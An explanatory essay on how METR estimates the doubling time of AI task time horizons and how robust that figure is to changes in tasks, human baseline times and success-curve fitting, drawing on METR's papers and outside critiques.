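# How robust is METR's estimate of the doubling time of AI task time horizons?

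## How METR turns task results into a doubling time

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper. The accompanying announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years.

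Ordinary benchmarks rarely yield a trend that long. The tasks in each one tend to be about equally difficult, so models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them, and comparing 2019 with 2025 requires using different tests. David Rein, a co-author, said in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, that METR wanted a single vertical axis for the whole period. The time a task takes a human can serve as that axis, since it puts tasks that take a few seconds and tasks that take a day on the same scale.

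A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it would take a competent person with no prior knowledge of the project. It does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Tasks and human times

METR assembled about 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take from a minute to many hours. One of the easier tasks is writing a short script to process a data file. RE-Bench contributed six machine-learning research tasks, such as repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it. The remaining 66 are the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of several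 files probably holds a password.

METR built SWAA because models from before 2023 fail everything that takes a person more than a minute. Without SWAA's short tasks, GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would have no measurable horizon, and the trend line could not extend back that far.

For HCAST, METR paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks while being timed. These baseliners worked in the same computer environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating one another's times. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. It calculated each task's human time as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of their n times. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, while their ordinary average is two and a half. Rein says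 METR chose the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others, and it did not want the slowest to dominate.

METR got the remaining human times in other ways. For 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, it had no successful human attempt, so its staff estimated the time. It counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours, because the people who attempted those tasks were told to get the best score they could rather than to finish. METR employees did the SWAA tasks themselves, in a web app that timed them until they answered.

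METR excludes all failed human attempts when it measures how long tasks take. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) defends this by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but acknowledges that counting failures would lengthen the measured times.

### From runs to a horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times, inside a program that let it run commands and read the results. METR has since reduced the number of attempts to six. GPT-2 could not hold enough text to use that program, so METR entered zeros for it on HCAST and RE-Bench, where the much stronger GPT-3 scored zero.

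METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, it sets the passing threshold at human level. On HCAST this is the target the baseliners were aiming for, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = ½, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

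The formula is easier to read as odds. With natural logarithms, it is equivalent to p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If a model has a one-hour horizon and β = 1, its odds of success are two to one on a half-hour task, four to one on a 15-minute task, and one to two on a two-hour task. Four to one is 80%, so this model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model when the paper appeared, was close to this example, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

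The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, with each task weighted by 1/√n, where n is the number of similar tasks in its family. Sixteen variants of one puzzle therefore have a total weight of 4, rather than the 16 they would have if all tasks counted equally. A single unrelated task has a weight of 1 either way. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the quantity that the fit maximises as the sum over tasks of w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)), where w is the task's weight and S is the share of runs that passed. The same post describes an error in earlier fits, since corrected, that had mostly inflated the horizons of the strongest models.

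Item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams, uses a similar curve but estimates each question's difficulty from the test-takers' answers. METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes humans. Testing a new model therefore never changes an earlier model's horizon, but any error in t directly causes an error in h.

Human time predicts success well overall. A straight line on log human time accounts for 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. METR describes the logistic curves as fitting "fairly" well, with a jump in success at one minute, where the tasks switch from SWAA to HCAST.

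### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is ordinary least squares, the standard way of drawing a straight line through points. Each frontier model contributes one point, with its release date across and the logarithm of its horizon up:

log h = a + b × (release date)

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. It is 207 days in the updated paper (95% interval 166 to 240) and was 212 days in the March 2025 version (interval 171 to 249). A doubling time of 207 days means that horizons grow 3.4-fold a year, and the interval corresponds to yearly growth of about 2.9-fold to 4.6-fold.

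The March version fits the line to only eleven models, most of them recent. In a least-squares fit, points with outlying dates have the most influence on the slope, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 affect the slope b more than any single 2024 model does. METR argues in its January note that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Because a straight line has only one slope, the 207-day doubling time averages over any changes in pace. Growth has been faster since 2024, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add METR's newest evidence on this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For the long-run trend, METR (2026) estimated 196 days in January using TH1.1, its enlarged set of 228 tasks, and kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

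The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates drawing a fresh set of tasks. METR randomly picks task families from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. It then refits the horizons and the line, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. Starting with families and tasks is sensible because runs of the same task often have the same result, so repeating them adds less information than the number of runs suggests. For example, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, passes every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

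So with other tasks of the same kind, the estimate would probably fall between 166 and 240 days. The resampling treats the human times as exact, uses the same models throughout, and always assumes a straight-line trend. METR's announcement expressed fair confidence in one to four doublings a year, which is a doubling time of about 90 days to a year. This much wider range is a fair indication of how much uncertainty METR attributed to sources that a bootstrap can't measure.

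### Level and slope

METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, but the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them. The success rates of any two models across tasks correlate at 0.73 on average, and at 0.40 after METR adjusts for task length. A sample of unusually easy tasks therefore raises every model's horizon. If each measured log h is the true value plus an error c that all models share, the line shifts up by c, which changes the intercept a but not the slope b.

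Much of the argument over the seven-month figure depends on the difference between the level of the horizons and their slope. The level is their size at a given date, and the slope is their rate of growth, which sets the doubling time. METR's estimates of the level are less certain than its estimate of the doubling time. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR's January note gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about eleven times the bottom. For the doubling time, the top of the interval is less than one and a half times the bottom.

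The slope matters far more for forecasts than the measured horizon does, as an example in the paper shows. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, about 257 times as long, or almost exactly eight doublings. At the example's doubling time of 218 days, a one-month horizon would arrive 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were half the measured one, reaching a month would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were really twice as long, the one-month horizon would arrive another 4.8 years later.

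Even a large error in the level of the horizons has a limited effect. If every horizon is ten times too long, the slope of the trend stays the same, but the trend needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doublings to reach any given length. At 218 days per doubling, that adds about two years, the figure in METR's announcement.

The argument covers only errors that change every model's horizon by the same factor. Later models get their horizons from longer tasks, so an error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend line. METR's January note reports a concern of this kind from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts and a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The note's author expects little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000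 in length.

Rough arithmetic supports both points. Six years at 207 days per doubling is 10.6 doublings. If the measured horizons were right in 2019 but twice as long as they should be by 2025, with the error building up evenly, one of those doublings would be an artefact. The true doubling time would then be about 228 days, which is still inside METR's interval. If the same error built up over only two years, the true doubling time for that period would be nearly 290 days instead of 207. An error that changes the long-run slope only modestly could therefore badly mislead anyone fitting a recent stretch alone.

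### The checks in Appendix H

METR also varied its method in eight groups of checks, listed in Appendix H of the updated paper (Appendix D in the March version). It ran them on a slightly earlier version of the analysis, with a slightly different set of baselines and different rules for what counted as a success, so even an exact result from them would not be directly comparable with 207 days.

| Group | What METR changed | Result in the March 2025 text |
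|---|---|---|
| Shape of the trend | Linear and hyperbolic curves in place of the exponential | Both fit poorly; the exponential has an R² of at least 0.96 |
| Mix of task lengths | Reweighted the tasks to other spreads of length | None |
| Task difficulty | Other ways of estimating it | None |
| Baseliner ability | Only the most trusted baseliners; only the best or the worst time per task; random noise in the times | For noise only, as a shift in a forecast date |
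| Choice of tasks | Left out RE-Bench | None |
| Family weights | Equal weights, or 1/n | For equal weights only, as a shift in a forecast date |
| Model dates | Estimated training date in place of release date | None |
| Scoring | Partial credit in place of pass or fail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises to nearly two hours; METR thinks the slope comes out too steep |

The text gives no doubling time for any of the eight. METR describes the results as "largely robust" to these changes, and for half of the groups it gives readers no other information. The paper does give doubling times for other checks, including the 80% horizon and a separate benchmark of software fixes.

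The forecast date in the table is the date at which models reach a one-month horizon. METR perturbed the data 10,000 times for each source of error and recorded the resulting dates. With all sources combined, the middle 80% of the dates spanned about two years around late 2029, and most of the spread came from the limited number of tasks and runs. The date depends on the trend's level as well as the doubling time, but it still allows a rough bound on error in the doubling time. A one-year delay spread over eight doublings adds about 46 days to each, so a much larger error would have shown up in the range of dates.

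METR published its data and code, so outsiders can supply numbers that the appendix lacks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

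## Checks that change the set of tasks

METR's seven-month estimate comes from one set of tasks, and a different set might give a different estimate. METR and outside analysts have removed tasks, split them into groups, added new ones and tried a different benchmark. They report doubling times from about 70 days to about eight months, though several of these checks also change something besides the tasks.

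### Leaving out SWAA, RE-Bench and the family weights

SWAA is an obvious candidate for removal, since METR rates its quality below that of some easy benchmarks outside software in its January note. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a doubling time of 172 days using only HCAST and RE-Bench and models released from 2023 to 2025, compared with 207 days using all the tasks and the full six years. Kwa, West and colleagues consider the difference within the margin of error.

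Removing the SWAA tasks also shortens the period the trend covers from six years to two. GPT-3 passes 65% of SWAA and GPT-3.5 passes 95%, but both fail almost all the other tasks. Without SWAA, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have no measurable horizon, so the trend starts with GPT-4.

The shorter period probably explains most of the gap between 172 and 207 days. METR later fitted a line to models released since 2023, still including SWAA, and got 165 days. The two fits use different models, because the later one runs to the end of 2025, but SWAA seems to make little difference once the period is similar. In its March 2026 post, METR found that dropping either SWAA or the family weights changes horizons by less than 10%. If one of these changes raised the earliest horizon by 10% and lowered the latest by 10%, the growth between them would shrink by 0.29 of a doubling. Over about five doublings,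 that would lengthen the doubling time by roughly ten days.

SWAA mainly makes the estimate more precise. In an early version without it, METR used nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. When it kept only the 2024 models, the estimate fell to three months. An even earlier version used only HCAST and models released within six months of one another, and its forecast of the time horizon one year ahead ranged from 30 minutes to two years.

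*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, argues that human time predicts success well only because the data include SWAA. When a commenter removed SWAA, success still fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 points before, but human time explained 51% of the variation instead of 83%. A METR author replied that narrowing the range of task lengths always lowers this percentage, and that length would explain nothing if every task took 47 minutes. That seems right, but it also means the 83% is a poor guide to how well length predicts success among the longer tasks that determine the newest models' horizons.

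METR published no doubling time for RE-Bench. The set is small, and no model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than 11% of it, roughly what the curve would predict for eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed 40%. Removing RE-Bench should therefore matter mainly for the newest models, and a later result for Claude Opus 4.6 supports this.

### Messier tasks

Real work is often badly specified, and feedback on it can be slow or missing. To see whether models improve more slowly on such work, Kwa and colleagues gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each of 16 "messiness" factors it had, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or no way to check an answer. With each extra point, the models' success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length predicted.

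METR also split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, though they were lower in the messier half.

Equal gains in success rate can correspond to different gains in horizon. On METR's curve with β = 1, a rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the horizon by nine, while a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies it by six. If the curve is equally steep for both halves, equal percentage-point gains would imply that the horizon grew at least as fast on the messier half, which starts from a lower success rate. METR did not publish a separate doubling time for either half.

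Even the messier half of the tasks is fairly tidy, which limits this check. The average messiness score is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8, while METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The messiness factors also don't reliably predict what a model will find difficult. When METR scrambled the file names in a search task, the human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original wording had led o1 to search for a report under a slightly wrong name.

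### SWE-bench Verified

METR also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real issues from open-source projects such as Django. It found a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days it found for 2024 models on its own tasks.

METR attributes the discrepancy on SWE-bench Verified to the human times. The benchmark has no timed attempts. Instead, annotators guessed which of four time bands each task would fall into for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to each task in the lowest band, under 15 minutes. When it paid baseliners to do four of those tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two tasks in the band from one to four hours took about as long as the annotators had guessed.

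The error affects weak models most because their horizons depend on the easiest tasks. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 0.83 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while the stronger o1 has horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Between the two models, the horizon doubles 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified and 2.6 times on METR's tasks. As a crude correction, multiplying Claude 3 Opus's SWE-bench Verified horizon by 33/3.9 and leaving o1's unchanged reduces the 5.9 doublings to 2.9.

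METR's explanation could account for the gap, although it is based on four timed tasks. It also makes SWE-bench Verified weaker independent support for the seven-month figure. The benchmark shows exponential growth, but its doubling time depends heavily on how long the easy tasks really take.

### The move to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR changed its task set. It removed 15 of the 170 tasks, revised 53 and added 73 more from HCAST, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, but attributes only a small share of the changes in horizons to the switch.

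The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed with the new set of tasks, going from 195.8 days to 196.5. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) to 131 (107 to 161), which raises growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The change of tasks accounts for all or nearly all of that rise.

Comparing two models released 713 days apart shows how this happened. The TH1 figure used here for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is METR's later estimate, which is slightly below the 59 minutes METR first published.

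| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Growth | 10.4-fold | 17.1-fold |
| Doublings | 3.37 | 4.10 |
| Doubling time | 211 days | 174 days |

The horizons of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both stayed within their old confidence intervals, but the doubling time between the two models fell by more than a month. Most of the change comes from GPT-4, whose horizon fell by nearly two minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by four minutes, which is a much smaller change on a log scale. METR ran this version of GPT-4 on the old software with the new tasks, so the new software can't have caused its fall. Among more recent models, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

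METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of having no rigid rule for choosing tasks. It adds that 131 days lies within the TH1 interval, but acknowledges that this is limited reassurance. The interval describes an entirely new set of tasks, while about two-thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, so the estimate should usually move less.

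The stability of the 196-day doubling time is also somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because both fits use the same old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which strongly influence the slope. The comparison shows that new long tasks don't disrupt the long-run trend, but it can't show how a new set of short tasks would affect it.

### Private tasks

If a task's solution is on the internet, a model may pass by remembering it. Newer models train on newer data, so leaked solutions would tend to raise later horizons more than earlier ones and make the slope too steep. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes this argument and also criticizes the human times. METR's estimate for the contributor's own task relied on hours reported by a tester, and both the tester and the contributor earned more if the number was higher. METR's data also list 18 hours for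 the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version. However, dropping all tasks with estimated times barely changed the contributor's forecast.

Keeping only the fully private HCAST tasks appeared to make a large difference, delaying the contributor's forecast for month-long tasks to 2039. METR staff replied that this filter had also removed SWAA, whose problems METR never published, and with it every model before GPT-4. When the contributor restored SWAA, the forecast moved to mid-2030, half a year later than with all the tasks.

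A METR author ran the same check and got a doubling time of roughly eight months, with wide error bars. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were HCAST tasks with the strictest privacy label. The author estimated that cutting 170 tasks to 32 widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3, and that losing two-thirds of the period widens them by another factor of three, so a check without SWAA is about seven times less precise than the paper. Without SWAA and RE-Bench, some of the resampled trends sloped downwards, and the 80% range for the arrival of a one-month horizon ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. Leaks that steepened the trend would explain why eight months is a little slower than seven, but there are too few data to distinguish that difference from chance.

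METR's March 2026 post repeats the comparison with TH1.1 and newer models. METR counted 34 of the 228 tasks as public: one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. Without them, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

RE-Bench accounts for almost all of that drop. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 scored 86% on one and 100% on the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. These four tasks are also optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is good at in general. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

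A 40% cut in one model's time horizon is about 0.7 of a doubling, or three months of progress at the 131-day pace. That is a big change for one model, but it would have a much smaller effect on the slope of a trend fitted to that model and ten others. The effect would be largest in a fit to only the latest releases.

### Few tasks, on familiar topics

*How to game the METR plot* raises a different concern about the recent trend. During 2025 the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and TH1 has only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed around 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and none of the six that take two to four, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons, in which case that decision would have helped determine the model's 59-minute horizon.

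With so few tasks, small gains in score become large gains in horizon. One commenter on the post put the average scores of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 66%, 70% and 75%, yet Opus 4.5 has about three times the horizon of o3. This objection applies to the horizon estimated for each recent model and to the slope over 2025, but much less to a six-year trend. In its January note, METR accepts that the shortage of tasks over two hours is a growing problem, and Kinniment and colleagues have since tested models on longer tasks.

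The post also objects that developers can read what the tasks are about. The HCAST paper describes each task, and most of the ones that take a couple of hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies train for anyway. The post doesn't claim that companies train for METR's graph, but a company could buy or generate thousands of similar problems, and its model would then do better on METR's tasks than on software work in general.

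Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent this, because it can happen even if the model has never seen the task itself. METR largely concedes this in its January note. Developers can train on anything a program can grade, so to build a gradable test that doesn't overstate models' abilities, METR would need more realistic training environments than the companies have. If developers have trained harder on these topics over time, which seems likely, the objection applies to the slope of the trend. The growth would still be real on tasks of this kind, so the objection mostly casts doubt on what the doubling time implies about other work.

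The post also suggests that the trend may be close to a tautology, since the models' average scores and the spread of task lengths are enough to reproduce it. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, said that other curves also give an exponential, and attributed the trend to tasks being spread roughly evenly on a log scale while raw scores rose at a roughly steady rate. That steady rise is an empirical finding, and the horizon would have stalled if scores had. But the doubling time still depends on the task set, which determines how a gain in benchmark score translates into hours.

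### Unrealistic tasks

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* rejects the graph altogether. It begins with differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones: software scores every answer, no other agents are involved, and few tasks punish a single mistake. Witkin thinks the headline result should have been that no model in METR's paper passed 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin also checked 35 of the paper's 46 HCAST task families and found that the solutions were public for eleven and only the problems were public for another ten.

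The 30% figure concerns the level of the time horizons. METR did not comment before the essay came out, but it had already addressed the corresponding claim about slope in its paper, which found that success rose as much on messy tasks as on clean ones. That finding covers only METR's tasks, none of which is as messy as writing a research paper. In a reply to the HCAST contributor, a METR author ranked the organisation's claims from most to least confident: that there is some exponential trend on these tasks, the precise doubling time, the horizons themselves, and how far any of these results carry over to real software work. Witkin's complaint about realism concerns the last of these.

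Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. METR's January note says that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. At 207 days per doubling, that is a lag of three to four years, if both grow at the same rate. The measure may not fit some kinds of work at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success, and the note's author doesn't know why.

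In a comment on Witkin's essay at Transformer, a reader objected that METR had found similar trends in other domains. Witkin replied that those benchmarks share the flaws of METR's own, often use guessed human times, and are all ones that AI companies tune their models for. In Witkin's view, the graph shows that AI is getting better at software engineering, which everyone knew, but gives no usable information about how fast. That conclusion is too strong for the long-run trend. For the true doubling time over six years to be fourteen months instead of the measured seven, the flaws would have to inflate the latest horizons about 40-fold relative to the earliest. None of the checks on private or messy tasks suggests an error that large.

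Witkin's most direct argument about slope is that specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's baseliners did, but would have little room to improve on the short ones. METR's time estimates for the long tasks would then be too high, and the true doubling time would be longer than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler reworked the human times and found that the doubling time barely changed, but could not test for a related bias: stronger baseliners may have taken the harder tasks.

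## Checks that change the human times and the success curve

METR can get a time horizon wrong by misjudging how long the tasks take humans or by fitting the wrong success curve. Either mistake could change the newest models' horizons by a third or more, but the doubling time usually changes much less.

### Noise in the human times

In its March 2026 post, METR estimated how noisy its human times are. For timed tasks, it measured how much successful attempts at the same task varied. For tasks with only estimated times, it relied on other tasks where it could compare an estimate with later timed attempts. It concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the noise, but when METR released TH1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight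 hours or more.

Random errors in the human times mostly cancel out across the whole task set. METR's January note on limitations says that adding random noise to these times had little effect on the paper's results. But the errors don't cancel among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to have one of the longest recorded times if its error was upward. Most of the longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR thinks. Only the strongest models' horizons depend much on those tasks, so the noise inflates the newest horizons and leaves older ones nearly unchanged.

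METR tried two corrections. The simpler was to cap every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. The other, called simulation-extrapolation, relies on the fact that METR can't remove the noise from its data but can add more. METR made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels and refitted the horizons. It then fitted a curve to the results:

h(λ) = h(0) × e^(bλ)

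Here λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and b measures how strongly noise lengthens the horizon. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates to data with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduces the horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

The size of the cut is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. METR says it can't rule out a true cut anywhere from zero to 60%.

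A calculation with two models illustrates how such a cut changes the doubling time. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on TH1.1. Opus 4.6 came out about 1,060 days later. The table varies only the horizon of Opus 4.6 and includes the ends of its 95% interval, which are 5.3 and 66 hours according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doublings since GPT-4 | Two-point doubling time |
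|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (METR's estimate) | 7.7 | 138 days |
| 7 hours 38 minutes (corrected for noise) | 7.0 | 151 days |
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 6.5 | 163 days |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 10.1 | 104 days |

Cutting the newest horizon by 36% lengthens the doubling time by 9%, but the same cut matters far more over a short period. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. If Opus 4.5's horizon stays at five hours, the cut lengthens the doubling time between the two models from about two months to about four.

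### Errors that vary with task length

A simple formula separates the errors that affect the doubling time from those that don't. Suppose that a task's recorded time t depends on its true time T as t = cT^γ. Horizons are human times, so they have the same error:

log h(measured) = log c + γ log h(true)

The factor c changes only the level of the time horizons. The exponent γ multiplies the slope of the trend, so the true doubling time is γ times the measured one. If METR overestimates human times more for long tasks than for short ones, γ is above 1 and progress is slower than measured. SWE-bench Verified had this kind of error, since its annotators underestimated the times for easy tasks but not for hard ones.

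Many of METR's choices mainly affect c. METR's January note says using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the average human time by about 25%. It also says top engineers, such as AI company employees, would be faster than the baseliners. This affects only c if they are faster by the same factor on every task.

Leaving out failed attempts could affect γ as well. On many of the longer tasks, people fail more than half the time, and those who succeed are probably the faster ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated how long these tasks take, and so how fast AI is progressing. They left the failures out partly because the pay scheme rewarded baseliners for giving up early and moving on to a task they were more likely to finish, so a failure after 20 minutes may be weak evidence of how long the task takes.

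In November 2026, ErnestScribbler added the failed attempts back in, which raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the earliest model's horizon rose by 28% and the latest model's by 47%, the growth between them would increase by a factor of only 1.47/1.28, or 1.15, which is a fifth of a doubling. This small effect helps explain why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. The reanalysis also allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

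ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would take a typical baseliner longer than the recorded times suggest, and progress would be faster than METR's estimate. For example, if the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the shortest, correcting for this would add one doubling to the 7.7 in the table and reduce the two-point doubling time from 138 days to about 122. Witkin argues that specialists would save the most time on long tasks, which would make progress slower than METR's estimate. No data on who did which task has settled either point.

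Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead is roughly fixed, so it takes up a much larger share of a ten-minute task than of a ten-hour one. Subtracting it would shorten the horizons of models from around 2023 and make later growth look faster.

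Knowledge of the code matters even more. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors and METR staff on a few real issues from an internal METR project. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Three issues that took a maintainer five minutes took the contractors 69 to 93 minutes, and one that took a maintainer 20 minutes took a contractor 113 minutes. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times.

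The horizons would be much shorter if measured in maintainers' time. They might also grow faster, because the gap was widest on the quickest issues, but four issues are too few to estimate how much faster. The gap should be smaller on METR's benchmark tasks, which are designed to need little background knowledge.

Most of these biases would make METR's estimated doubling time too long. The main exception METR has measured is noise in the longest tasks, which would make the estimate too short but affects few models.

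### The 80% horizon and other ways of counting success

Many people would want an AI system to succeed more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but double at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207 for 50% horizons.

This agreement doesn't independently confirm how fast models are improving on tasks they can do reliably, because METR reads both horizons off the same curve. The two doubling times can differ only if β, the steepness of the curve, rises or falls over time, so their similarity shows only that newer models' curves have not become much steeper or flatter. Using one curve for both horizons also means that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR points out in its January note.

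METR can't measure time horizons at much higher success rates. Its January note says some tasks are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task lengths. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. It is unknown whether horizons at that level of reliability double every seven months.

The level of the 80% horizon is in dispute. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. This put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss argues that, among tasks of a given length, the unusually hard ones lower the average success rate more than the unusually easy ones raise it.

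METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR had got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models, using a model similar to Moss's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model was treating noise in the estimated times as real differences in difficulty, and Moss agreed that this could explain the gap. Either way, Moss treats the gap as a change in the level of the horizons. Moss's doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which matches the 131 days METR found for models since 2023.

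One proposed measure gives a much shorter doubling time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than the human baseliners. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

Much of the difference comes from defining the horizon as the task length at which the model's and humans' success curves cross. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so both curves fall, and a small rise in one can move the crossing point a long way. If the model's curve has steepness β and the human curve has steepness β′, the crossing point grows β/(β − β′) times as fast as the 50% horizon on a log scale. A human curve about 72% as steep as the model's would be enough to shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9.

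The human curve is also unreliable. METR's usual method gives the baseliners a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, again because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up.

METR's check with partial credit has a similar problem, because all the SWAA tasks are pass or fail while the RE-Bench tasks have graded scores, so partial credit can raise results only on the longer tasks. This may be why METR thinks the slope comes out too steep. The check was more useful for the narrower question of whether o3 lies above the long-run trend, which it does with either kind of scoring.

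### The shape of the success curve

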